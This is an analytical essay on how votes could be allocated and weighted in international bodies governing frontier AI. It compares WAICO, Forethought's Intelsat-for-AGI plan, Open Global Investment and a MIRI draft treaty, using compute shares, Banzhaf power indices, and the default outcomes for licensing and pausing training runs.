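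Magliveras thinks WAICO might go beyond discussing the alignment of rules and produce legally binding principles without a new treaty, which would make the two-thirds vote much more important. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO mostly brings together activities that China already carries out with individual countries.

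Under the formal rules, China has no veto and the other members can outvote it. At a full meeting of 38, 13 members can block a decision, so the 13 African states on the August list could do it by themselves, while China would need 12 allies. Paying more does not bring extra votes, whether through the annual contributions that members owe or through additional gifts, which governments, companies and individuals can make if the Council approves. Annual contributions depend on a member's class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten classes plus one for the least developed countries.

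China also has influence beyond its vote, since it hosts the headquarters and has promised training, regional cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 argues that an institution can shape accepted practice by training officials and setting technical standards. If they are right, counting votes will miss most of what China gains. China also has little reason to resist equal votes while the other members cannot use them to restrict Chinese laboratories.

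The United States, the other main holder of the technology, could apply to join because membership is open to all states, but the Council approves applications. If the Council uses its ordinary rule, 13 of the 38 members could block the application. If admitted, the United States would have one vote, the same as Dominica.

### Equal votes with stronger powers

Equal voting would be harder to maintain in an organisation that regulated frontier AI. In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang proposes a stronger WAICO that would monitor states' compliance with safety standards. All states would have equal standing in its main assemblies, to prevent technologically advanced states from dominating.

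Huang proposes separate bodies for the most sensitive work, including a Compute Resource Consortium and a facility for evaluating frontier models. Each would have its own treaty protocol and "tailored voting rules". Huang gives no voting thresholds for these bodies, so the main difficulty remains unresolved. If the evaluation facility gave the United States and China a veto, they could block a finding against one of their own models, regardless of the assembly's view. The facility would answer to the governing council, but this would prevent such a block only if the council could overrule the facility.

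Huang wants states to start with a general convention and accept further obligations through protocols as agreement grows. This creates a second difficulty, because a state that holds the technology could join the convention and vote in the assembly but decline the protocol that lets inspectors test its models.

Huang also wants a civil society council in which affected communities, developers and governments have an equal voice. The council would only advise, so it would not give affected communities a vote on whether a model is safe enough.

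The European Union already varies voting rights by task in a narrower field, through EuroHPC, its joint body for supercomputers. EuroHPC is taking on AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for AI. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* amended EuroHPC's founding rules in January 2026. A note by the Council of the EU on the draft describes a change to participating states' voting rights on the governing board to fit the gigafactory work. The draft also strengthened the safeguards for gigafactory projects that include organisations from non-participating states.

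### Who would own Intelsat for AGI?

Of these proposals, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has the most detailed voting rule. Its plan is modelled on Intelsat. The proposed organisation would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and its members would stop training frontier models outside it.

The proposal has nine founding states. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence with one another. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. The proposal leaves Taiwan out of this group to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary investor.

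Votes follow equity, meaning shares in the project:

| Owner | Share of equity | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | yes |
| States in good standing | 10% | unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | yes for states, no for companies |

A state outside the project is "in good standing" if it has not tried to train very large models without permission and has not attacked the members. These states share 10% of the equity for free, half divided equally and half by population. If every state other than the founders qualified, India would get about one percentage point of the equity and Barbados about 0.03.

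This 10% seems to give states in good standing a share of the profits but no say in decisions. The draft treaty attached to the proposal lists influence over decisions among the additional benefits that only members get, and only states that have put up more than 1% of the investment sit on the board. However, the draft also says that votes are proportional to equity, which suggests that the 10% does come with votes.

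Non-holders would also get paid access to some of the models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A state that lost its good standing would lose all of this, which gives non-holders an incentive to comply. They would have little or no power to object. Forethought concedes that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to put any international check on AGI.

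### Ordinary decisions and major ones

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block them alone. The reasoning is that the most likely alternative to such a project is US control without partners, and that the United States would not join on much weaker terms.

Major decisions need more. The draft treaty lists them, and they include:

- choosing the company that builds the AGI
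- limits on the values and goals that developers give the models
- deploying a model or releasing its weights
- excluding a state that wants to invest
- deciding whether a state is in good standing
- enforcing the agreement and amending the treaty.

The list omits some major decisions. Members need the organisation's approval to train a model above 10^27 operations outside the project, but that approval is not on the list, so a simple majority would apparently be enough. Pausing the project's own training is not on the list either. Two thirds of the votes must approve a general policy on scaling up safely, which might require pauses in some circumstances. Outside that policy, the United States could order or refuse a pause by itself.

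The proposal gives two different rules for major decisions. Its summary requires both two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. Forethought describes the note as work in progress, so the difference may be an oversight, but it changes who controls the organisation.

### Can 52% become two thirds?

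At first sight the United States would need help to reach two thirds even without the founders' test, because it owns only 52% of the equity. But some of the equity carries no votes. If the votes counted represent *V* percentage points of equity, the American share of them is

52 / *V*.

This is at least two thirds whenever *V* is 78 or less.

| Equity whose owners can vote | *V* | US share of votes | Two thirds alone? |
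|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | yes |
| Founders and states in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | yes |
| Founders and states that have bought the whole 23% | 90 | 57.8% | no |
| All of these | 100 | 52.0% | no |

Forethought does not make this calculation, which rests on two assumptions. The first is that non-voting equity is excluded from the total, so two thirds means two thirds of the votes that exist. The second is that the founders hold their full shares from the start, while the 23% goes on sale in stages, as the proposal intends.

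On those assumptions, the United States could at first take every major decision alone. It would keep that power until other states had bought more than one percentage point of the equity if states in good standing have votes, or more than 11 points if they do not. Companies do not vote, so the United States would keep its two thirds indefinitely if companies bought the whole 23%.

The United States could also prolong this period. The timing of share sales is not listed as a major decision, so a simple majority could delay them. Excluding a willing investor is listed as one, but a state with two thirds of the votes could still do it. Such a state could also amend the treaty to make its position permanent. The arrangement is meant to be temporary, with a permanent treaty due by 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever comes first. But the first decisions to deploy AGI may well be made in the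 early years.

### What the founders' test adds

Under the founders' test, the United States would need the votes of five of the other eight founders for any major decision. Any four founders could block a decision, including the release of a model, even if they held only a few percent of the equity.

The Banzhaf index indicates the size of the change. During the period when the United States alone has two thirds of the votes, it has 100% of the power over major decisions without the test. With the test, a winning combination needs the United States and at least five of the eight others. The United States then has 93 swings and each of the others has 35, which gives it about 25% of the power and each of them about 9%. The United States keeps its veto in both cases.

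The two-thirds threshold matters more once states have bought the remaining equity. If all 100 points carry votes, the United States needs almost 15 points from others to pass a major decision. The eight other founders hold 15 between them, so the founders can narrowly pass one on their own, with 67%. If the eight have equal shares and one refuses, the remaining founders need some support from non-founders.

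Even then, outsiders could not block a united group of founders. If China, the other main holder, bought the entire 23% and every state in good standing voted with it, they would have 33% of the votes, a third of a percentage point short of a blocking minority. China could thus invest hundreds of billions of dollars and still need at least one founder's vote to block a decision.

The founders' test is a double majority that protects eight rich states, most of them non-holders, from the United States. It does not balance holders against non-holders, and it does not protect India, Barbados or China.

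Another way to stop the United States from deciding alone is to count non-voting equity in the total, so that the United States always has 52%. But before any shares were sold, the founders' 67% would be all the votes available, and almost any founder could block every major decision. A fixed margin above the largest member's votes, as in Intelsat's interim rule, would avoid both problems. If the United States had 67.5% of the votes, Intelsat's higher margin of 12.5 points would set the threshold at 80%.

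The summary also proposes hardware safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, all of them would have kill switches that each founder's leaders could use, and decrypting the model weights would require the cooperation of two thirds of the founders. The draft treaty keeps the division of data centres but omits the kill switches and shared encryption. These safeguards might restrain a government that ignored a vote, which no voting threshold can do, but they could not make an unwilling United States deploy a model or share its benefits.

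Forethought argues that the eight others would accept so little because they would otherwise have no control at all, and suggests that they form a coalition before approaching Washington. They could threaten to withhold chips and chip-making machines, or to close their markets to American AI. That leverage would be strongest before they signed. It would make sense for them to insist that the treaty itself include the founders' test, since a later amendment would need American agreement.

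### Buying votes in the companies

In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, private companies would develop AGI under their host government's regulation, and investors anywhere, including other governments, could buy shares in them. The model needs no new international organisation. Bostrom describes this arrangement as something like a dual veto, because a project would need the support of both the company and the host government.

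States without the technology could vote only as shareholders. A government with 5% of a company could vote on its directors but could not block a training run. If foreign governments together bought most of the voting shares, they could stop that company, but a rival in the same country could carry on. The shareholders would have no vote on the host government's rules. Poor states could buy very few shares, although they may be just as exposed to the technology.

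The model's advantage is that it could start with existing companies and stock markets, and governments could join one at a time. Critics object that it would legitimise a huge windfall for the founders and early investors of companies that increased the danger.

The table sets these rules side by side. For Intelsat for AGI it assumes that the founders hold the equity shares planned for them.

| Organisation or proposal | Who votes | Weights | Threshold | Who can block |
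|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 states, once all have ratified | equal | two thirds of those voting | 13 states, if all vote |
| Huang's stronger organisation | all members in the assemblies | equal, with special rules in some bodies | not specified | depends on rules not yet written |
| Intelsat for AGI, ordinary decisions | states with voting equity | equity | more than half | the United States |
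| Intelsat for AGI, major decisions, summary | the same | equity, plus a count of founders | two thirds of votes and six of nine founders | the United States, any four founders, or states with more than a third of the votes |
| Intelsat for AGI, major decisions, draft treaty | the same | equity | two thirds of votes | the United States, or states with more than a third of the votes |
| Open Global Investment | shareholders, with separate control by the host government | voting shares | set by each company | the host government, or holders of most voting shares |

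None of these rules requires a separate majority of non-holders, as the Montreal Protocol does for developing countries. WAICO's other members can block a measure only because they outnumber China, and they would lose some of that protection if enough holders joined. Intelsat for AGI could add such a requirement by making major decisions also depend on a majority of the states in good standing, with one vote each. That would give well over a hundred governments a collective veto on deployment, which the United States would probably refuse. It might more readily accept the same requirement for a narrower decision, such as declaring that a state is no longer in good standing.

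## Who would count as a holder of frontier AI, and how would votes be weighted?

A double-majority rule needs a list of holders, and a weighted vote needs a measure to set the weights. The IMF can look up its members' GDP, and Intelsat could count telephone traffic. For AI there are at least five possible measures, and they favour different states.

| Measure | Who gains | Can outsiders check it? | How a state could inflate it |
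|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | the United States, then China | partly, from customs records, chip sales and inspections | subsidise data centres, count unfinished ones, deny chips to rivals |
| Having trained a model above a capability level | the United States and China, then any state that can produce one good model | yes, if evaluators can test it, but proving who trained it is harder | train for the test, or relabel a modified copy of a downloaded model |
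| Control of chip production | Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and the United States | fairly well, because the advanced plants are few and large | subsidise plants at home |
| Financial contribution | rich states, with or without AI | yes, from the body's own accounts | pay more |
| Population | India and China | roughly, from censuses | overstate its census |

Financial contributions and population are the easiest bases for weighting votes to check, but they have the least to do with AI. If votes followed population, India would have about four times as many as the United States. A state that pays more to gain votes at least funds the body, but one that builds more compute to gain them may add to the danger the body exists to limit.

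### National shares of compute

In the newest study of national shares, the research group Epoch AI attributes 72% of AI compute since 2022 to the United States and about 10% to China. 何 (2026) reported on 28 October, in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, that the American share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI worked mainly from customs records, which are useful because plants in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips.

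Counting chips instead of their performance raises China's share to about 18%, because China relies more on weaker chips. This choice could therefore nearly double its votes. In an older count by Epoch AI, which measured clusters of AI chips by location, the United States had about three quarters of the total in May 2025 and China had 15%. The methods differ too much to show that China's share has since fallen.

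Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought chips with the combined performance of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate is about a third of China's total compute. To claim votes for those chips, China would have to declare them, which would help Washington find the smugglers.

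Inspecting only the largest sites would miss most of the world's compute. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports, from Epoch AI's data, that more than 60 very large AI data centres were in operation or under construction in July 2026, three of them in China. Their combined capacity equals about 27% of the compute already deployed worldwide.

A careless count can also be far off. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI (2026) gives for the whole world. Voronoi (2025) puts the United Arab Emirates second, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to be as fast as 120 H100s. Both counts probably include planned data centres. A treaty would have to count only chips that are installed and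 running, or governments could gain votes by announcing projects.

### How much compute does a frontier model need?

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan adds that outside estimates have typically been too high.

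A run of that size needs relatively little hardware. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second, and perhaps 40% of that in a long training run, so 32,000 H100s can do 10^26 operations in three months. Those chips are about 0.2% of Stanford HAI's figure for the world total. Some states with no frontier developer probably have that much hardware. China's 10% would be enough for about fifty such runs at once.

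Weighting votes by compute would exaggerate the differences between states in their ability to train a powerful model, because a state with a fiftieth of China's compute might also train one if it had the necessary people and methods.

Kaplan's disclosure covers most of the models but not all, and a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the largest ones may have used more compute. Developers also need compute for experiments and for serving customers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, still considers compute an important foundation of AI research. But Epoch AI finds that frontier laboratories probably don't use most of the world's AI compute, so a state can have a lot of compute and do little frontier work.

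Counting only the compute used to train frontier models would avoid some of this. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which uses Epoch AI's estimates, shows that the United States and China have nearly all of it. But these are the kind of outside estimates that Kaplan calls too high, and laboratories usually keep the true numbers secret. The measure would also penalise efficiency, since a government would lose votes if a developer in its country learned to train the same model with a tenth of the operations.

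### A line between holders and non-holders

A body that only needs to separate holders from non-holders could count a state as a holder once a developer there has trained a model using more than a set number of operations. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* already counts models this way, with a threshold of 10^23 operations. Training a model of that size costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so almost any government could afford to become a holder.

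Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would exclude most small states, but it would also miss some very capable models. Since June, Anthropic has proposed 10^25 as the threshold for regulating developers, and McCandlish expects that to bring more Claude models under the rules. In a voting rule, the lower threshold would make it cheaper for a state to qualify as a holder. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, the computing for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, and for one of 10^25 about $14 million. Either would be a low price for a vote equal to that of the United States, and a state would qualify even if the model it trained was poor.

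States would find it harder to buy holder status if the test measured what their models can do. The test has to cover the finished model, because training after pretraining can change a model's abilities a great deal. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before that later training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Scores depend partly on how the evaluators run the tests, so the body would need its own evaluators and access to unreleased models. A state that wanted to avoid a holder's obligations might have its developers hide what a model can do.

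### Three months behind

A capability test also has to account for models that anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier (Raschka 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Epoch AI, using a different index, finds an average lag of four months since January. Both compare released models, and the laboratories may have had stronger unreleased ones.

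If the capability level were fixed, any state with enough chips could run a qualifying model within months, so having one would no longer distinguish holders from other states. The test would have to be whether a developer in the state *trained* the model, and the level would have to rise with the frontier.

If the threshold moves with the frontier, a state could gain and lose holder status within weeks. Suppose a state counted as a holder only while its best model was less than 90 days behind the frontier, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was China's best. China would have qualified on 4 November, when the model's developer released the weights and the lag was 64 days, and would have lost that status before the month ended. A state should probably remain a holder for a couple of years after it last qualifies.

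Downloading a model does not give a state everything the model's developer has. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscriptions for an earlier model, Kimi K3, three days after unveiling it, because demand had outrun its computing capacity. A state with the weights but few chips can't offer the model to many people and may be unable to train a successor. It could still misuse the model or let others do so. For licences to train, it makes sense to count only states with frontier developers as holders. Rules on the use of released models would need cooperation from many more states.

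### Chip suppliers and Taiwan

The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need. Neither country clearly holds frontier AI, but either could delay its development. If they were counted as non-holders, each would have one vote in a group of perhaps 190, which is far too little for its importance.

Counting chip suppliers as holders could let them outvote the states that have the technology. If the United States and China were the only holders, a majority of the group would need both. Adding the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Germany, the four chip-supply states that Forethought proposes as founders of its Intelsat for AGI, would bring the group to six, and the four suppliers would have a majority on their own. A separate chamber for suppliers, like the one for mineral exporters in the Seabed Authority, would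 suit them better.

Weighting votes by chip production would be difficult because no state makes an advanced AI chip alone. An Nvidia chip is designed in the United States and made in Taiwan with Dutch machines, and it often uses Korean memory. If each of these contributions is indispensable, each state can claim credit for the whole chip. China would get few votes however the credit was divided, since Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

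Almost all the computing power behind notable AI models comes from a single chip manufacturer in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI. Taiwan is not a UN member, and China claims it. A body open only to states that the UN recognises would exclude Taiwan. If the body counted Taiwan's factories as China's, Taiwan's government would refuse to cooperate, and if it gave Taiwan a seat as a state, China would stay away.

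The World Trade Organization got around this problem by admitting Taiwan in 2002 as a "separate customs territory". Forethought's draft treaty could allow something similar, since it is open to "economic areas" as well as countries. Even so, it would be unwise to give states votes for chips produced on their territory, because that would give China another reason to take Taiwan.

### Companies own the machines

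Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All five are American. If votes were weighted by compute and assigned by the owner's nationality, the United States would therefore hold most of them, even though its government does not own these machines and may have little legal power to switch them off.

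One remedy is to count compute only where a government has the legal power to inspect it and stop a training run. A government that wanted votes would first have to pass laws giving it that power, which would make its promises credible. The United States, where company executives have so far agreed mainly to regulate themselves, might need new legislation.

The same test helps with foreign-owned data centres. When an American company runs a data centre in the Gulf, the host government can cut off the electricity, while the US government can give the company orders and restrict its supply of chips. If a state can count as a "holder" through either territory or legal authority, both governments have a claim to the same machines. Poleg divides models from several countries equally among those countries, and a treaty could divide data centres likewise. But a host that cannot inspect the machines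 should not get half the votes for them. For a decision such as a pause, who can enforce it matters more than who owns the data centre.

### Building more to get more votes

If votes are weighted by compute, governments have another reason to build it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that a region with a lot of compute already has leverage, because others will hesitate to cut it off from AI. Votes would add to that leverage. Companies spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, but they won't buy chips to help their government win votes, so governments would act on this extra incentive mainly through subsidies, building permits and export controls.

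Adding the same amount of compute raises a challenger's share more than the leader's. Suppose the United States holds 72% of the world's compute, China holds 10% and 18 other states hold 1% each. If the United States alone added compute equal to 10% of the present world total, its share would rise to 74.5%, while the same addition by China alone would raise China's share to 18.2%. A state can also raise its share by keeping chips from a rival, as American export controls already do.

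A treaty could weaken the link with a cap or with a compressed formula like the IMF's, which raises each share to a power below one. The table uses the same 20 states.

| Formula | United States | China | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes proportional to compute | 72% | 10% | 1% |
| Power of 0.95, as in the IMF's formula | 68% | 10.5% | 1.2% |
| Square root | 29% | 11% | 3.4% |
| 40% cap, with the excess shared equally | 40% | 12% | 2.7% |

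The cap removes the American incentive to add compute for votes, since more compute brings no more votes above 40%. It barely reduces China's incentive, because adding the same amount of compute as before would gain China 7.8 percentage points instead of 8.2. Square-root weighting would reduce that gain to 3.8 points.

However, square-root weighting gives small states more reward for building compute than proportional weighting does. A state that doubles its compute from 1% of the present total to 2% gains about 1.3 percentage points of the vote, compared with 1.0 under proportional weighting. Square-root weighting also lets allies gain votes by spreading out their existing compute. If the United States moved 1% of the world's compute to a friendly state that had 1%, their combined share of the vote would rise from 32.0% to 32.8%.

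Another option is to charge states annual dues on the same measure of compute that earns them votes, so that a state that exaggerated its compute would owe more. The body should also freeze voting weights during a pause, because otherwise states that obeyed the pause would lose votes to those that kept building.

### Keeping the groups and weights up to date

Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a state that stopped adding chips would lose half its share in seven months. Total capacity would grow nearly 400-fold in five years, the longest the IMF may wait between quota reviews. Shares need not change that fast, because several states can grow together, but five years between reviews still looks far too long.

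*Automatic recalculation* every year would keep up with changes in compute, and no member could veto the result. Members would instead fight over the count itself, so the officials who measure compute would need protection from pressure. Sudden jumps could also make a state lose its veto overnight. The body could smooth these jumps by averaging each state's yearly shares over three years. If it averaged the amounts of compute instead, the latest year would make up more than 70% of the total, because compute is growing so fast.

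An automatic formula, though, continues to apply even after it has become a poor measure. If a treaty had defined holders by training runs of 10^26 operations, its members would now have to reconsider the number. *Periodic review* allows for that, but it gives states that would lose votes a chance to refuse the change, as they have for years at the IMF.

*Promotion by vote* is the weakest of the three for admitting new holders. With the United States and China as the only holders and a majority needed in each group, either country could keep out a third. The non-holders might also object, since they would lose one of their stronger members. Demotion would be harder still, judging by the Montreal Protocol, where states have changed groups only at their own request.

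A combination would probably work better. Evaluators could apply published criteria every year, and a state that met them would become a holder unless two thirds of each group voted against it within, say, 60 days. The Seabed Authority uses a similar default for mining plans. Members could review the criteria every two years, and the old criteria would stay in force until members agreed on new ones.

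## Who would control frontier AI decisions under each rule?

We can compare the rules by applying each one to the same decisions in a hypothetical body of 14 states, with four holders (H1 to H4) and ten non-holders. H1 has 62 points, H2 has 18, H3 and H4 have 5 each, and each non-holder has 1, for a total of 100. The points could represent compute, money or some other measure. The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern of one dominant state, a distant rival and many small states resembles the real distribution.

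### Fourteen states and five rules

- **Equal votes:** each state has one vote and a decision needs two thirds, or ten of the 14.
- **Weighted majority:** a decision needs more than 50 points.
- **Weighted 85%:** a decision needs at least 85 points, the IMF's threshold for changing quotas.
- **Two groups:** as in the Multilateral Fund, a decision needs two thirds of the members and a majority of each group. That means ten states, including at least three holders and six non-holders.
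- **Two counts:** as in the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a decision needs 60% of the states, which means nine, and 60 points.

Every state votes, and the last four columns show each state's share of voting power on the Banzhaf index, which counts how often a state's vote turns a losing combination into a winning one.

| Rule | Who can pass a decision | Who can block one | H1 | H2 | H3 and H4, each | Each non-holder |
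|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | any ten states | any five states | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Weighted majority | H1 | H1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted 85% | H1 and H2, with H3, H4 or five non-holders | H1; H2; or H3, H4 and six non-holders | 39.3% | 39.3% | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| Two groups | three holders and seven non-holders, or four and six | any two holders, or any five states | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 6.1% |
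| Two counts | H1 and any eight others | H1, or any six states | 18.8% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

In the 85% row, for example, every winning combination includes H1 and H2, which have 80 points between them and need five more. H3, H4 or both join them in 3,072 combinations. In another 638, neither does, but at least five non-holders do. H1 and H2 are each indispensable in all 3,710 combinations, H3 and H4 in 386 each, and each non-holder in 126. The ten non-holders together have 13.3% of the power, but they can't block a decision, because the other four states have 90 points.

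With equal votes, the ten non-holders can pass any measure, including one that all four holders oppose. A weighted majority gives H1 complete control.

H1's 62 points have no effect under the two-group rule. H3 and H4, which have ten points between them, can block a decision together, while H1 can't block one alone. If H1 and H2 were the only listed holders, each would have a veto.

H1 might refuse to join on these terms, or insist on a clause that lets it leave easily. Treaties between founders of very unequal power are more likely to contain veto rights or exit clauses, according to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*.

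Under the two-count rule, H2 has 18 points but no more power than the smallest non-holder. Any combination that includes H1 has at least 62 points, and any combination without H1 has at most 38, so the only effect of counting points is to give H1 a veto.

### If the non-holders vote together

The index assumes that the states decide independently. If the ten non-holders always voted as a bloc, they would control every decision under equal votes. Under the two-group rule, they could block any decision but would need three holders to pass one.

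Under the two-count rule, H1 and the bloc could pass any decision together, and each could block any decision alone. The other three holders would have no power. H2 would have good reason to oppose this rule, since H1 could ignore H2 if it won the non-holders' support.

Voting together would help the non-holders much less under the 85% rule. Their ten points could carry H1 and H2 over the threshold, but so could H3 or H4 alone, with five points each. The bloc would have only 5.9% of the power, less than half of what the ten non-holders have when they vote separately.

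### If the rival catches up

Suppose H1 falls to 50 points and H2 rises to 30, with the other states unchanged.

| Rule | Who can pass a decision | Who can block one | H1 | H2 | H3 and H4, each | Each non-holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted majority | H1 and any other state | H1, or the other 13 together | 99.8% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Weighted 85% | as before | as before | 39.3% | 39.3% | 4.1% | 1.3% |
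| Two counts | H1 and eight others, including another holder; or H1 and all ten non-holders | H1; any six states; or H2, H3, H4 and one non-holder | 18.7% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.1% |

H2 has two thirds more points but almost no more power. Under the 85% rule, it already had a veto, and it and H1 together still have 80 points, short of the 85 they need. Under a weighted majority, H1 now needs one more point, which any state can supply. Under the two-count rule, H1 usually needs another holder to reach 60 points, but that holder can be H3 or H4 instead of H2.

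Changes in the points matter when they move a state across a threshold. Under the 85% rule, H2 has a veto only while it has more than 15 points. China's estimated share of AI compute is below that threshold when measured by performance (10%) and above it when measured by number of chips (18%). Under the two-count rule, a state needs more than 40 points for a veto, so if H1 and H2 had 40 each, neither would have one.

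### What a veto is worth

The value of a veto depends on the default outcome. If states may train frontier models unless the body orders them to stop, H1 can veto an order to stop its own runs, even if the other 13 states support it. If training requires a licence, H1's veto cannot secure one. H1 needs votes from other states, and a blocking minority can withhold them.

A blocking minority can then halt everyone by rejecting every application. Under the two-group rule, H3 and H4 could do this, and so could any five non-holders.

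The 14 states can divide for and against a proposal in 16,384 ways. The table gives the share of these in which a training run goes ahead. It assumes that states vote on the run's merits, so a state that would support a licence would oppose an order to stop, and vice versa.

| Rule | Run goes ahead if it needs a licence | Run goes ahead unless the body stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 9% | 91% |
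| Weighted majority | 50% | 50% |
| Weighted 85% | 23% | 77% |
| Two groups | 7% | 93% |
| Two counts | 15% | 85% |

Under the two-group rule, changing the default moves the figure from 7% to 93%. If every run needs a licence, no change of rule moves it by more than 43 percentage points. The default makes no difference under a weighted majority, because H1 can pass a licence or a stop order by itself. These figures aren't forecasts, because real governments don't divide at random.

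High thresholds cause much of this. In *Reconciling Power and Equality in International Organizations*, O'Neill and Peleg (2000) suspect that bodies adopt double thresholds above one half to favour the status quo. Their rule, voting by count and account, needs only a simple majority in each count. Their calculations and study of UN roll calls suggest that this is only slightly harder to meet than a simple majority of members.

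That result doesn't hold for a body with one dominant member. A simple majority of the 14 states would pass a proposal in 40% of the possible divisions, but the double majority would pass it in only 25%, because H1's 62 points give it a veto.

### Reversed defaults in trade and sanctions

The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses both defaults in the same committee. Under its predecessor, a government accused of breaking the trade rules could block a ruling against itself, because setting up a panel of judges and adopting its report both required consensus. The WTO reversed this rule, though the new system later ran into trouble (*Introduction: Anatomy of the WTO Impasse*). Under its *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994), the members must set up a panel by the second meeting at which a complaint is on the agenda, unless they all agree not to. The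 complaining state would have to join that consensus, so a panel is nearly automatic.

On 24 November 2026 the United States objected under both default rules. Brazil asked for a panel on American tariffs, and the United States refused, which it can do only once. At the same meeting, 132 members proposed filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body, which hears appeals. That decision needs consensus, so the United States blocked it by objecting. It was the group's 102nd such proposal, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). One state can therefore delay a panel only until the next meeting, but it can keep the Appellate Body empty for years.

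In 2015, the UN Security Council lifted sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. A resolution normally needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions if Iran broke the deal. The negotiators therefore made the return of the old sanctions the default (Galbraith 2015, *Ending Security Council Resolutions*). Any one of seven states could report a serious breach, and the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

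Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025. A resolution to continue the relief got four votes, according to Mishra's *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025). A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also got four. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to keep the relief in place, because that required a resolution to pass. Russia denied that the sanctions had returned, and Iran called any attempt to revive them void, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). Reversing the default can settle which rule formally applies, but the losing side may still not accept it.

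### A treaty with several defaults

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, combines several defaults. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, divide training runs by size:

| Training operations | Default |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | anyone may train |
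| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | no training without written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 | banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology |

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus. Each member can also veto decisions by a technical body that runs the agreement day to day. In the 14-state model, this would give H1 and H2 half the power each and leave the other 12 states with none. The 85% rule comes fairly close, giving H1 and H2 together more than three quarters of the power.

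In the middle band, China could stop an American run by withholding its inspectors' approval, and the United States could do the same to China. Once a run has started, however, a veto could apparently keep it going. If monitoring turns up worrying abilities, the technical body can order a pause, but either Council member could veto the order.

The draft also has an emergency procedure that lets the head of the technical body change the limits on training immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, so either member can end it by withholding approval.

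Scher and colleagues limit the number of states with a veto so that the agreement can adapt quickly. That makes sense for emergencies, but it gives non-holders no vote on a danger that the draft treats as a threat to everyone. The Council may invite some of them to its debates.

### The six decisions

The table gives the likely default for each decision an AI body would face. H1 alone can preserve the default under the 85% and two-count rules, while H2 alone can do so only under the 85% rule. Under the two-group rule, any two holders or any five non-holders can preserve it.

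| Decision | If nothing passes | What H1 can do with a veto | What five non-holders can do under the two-group rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| License a large run | no run | stop a rival's run | stop anyone's run |
| Order a pause | training continues | protect its own runs | protect the holders' runs |
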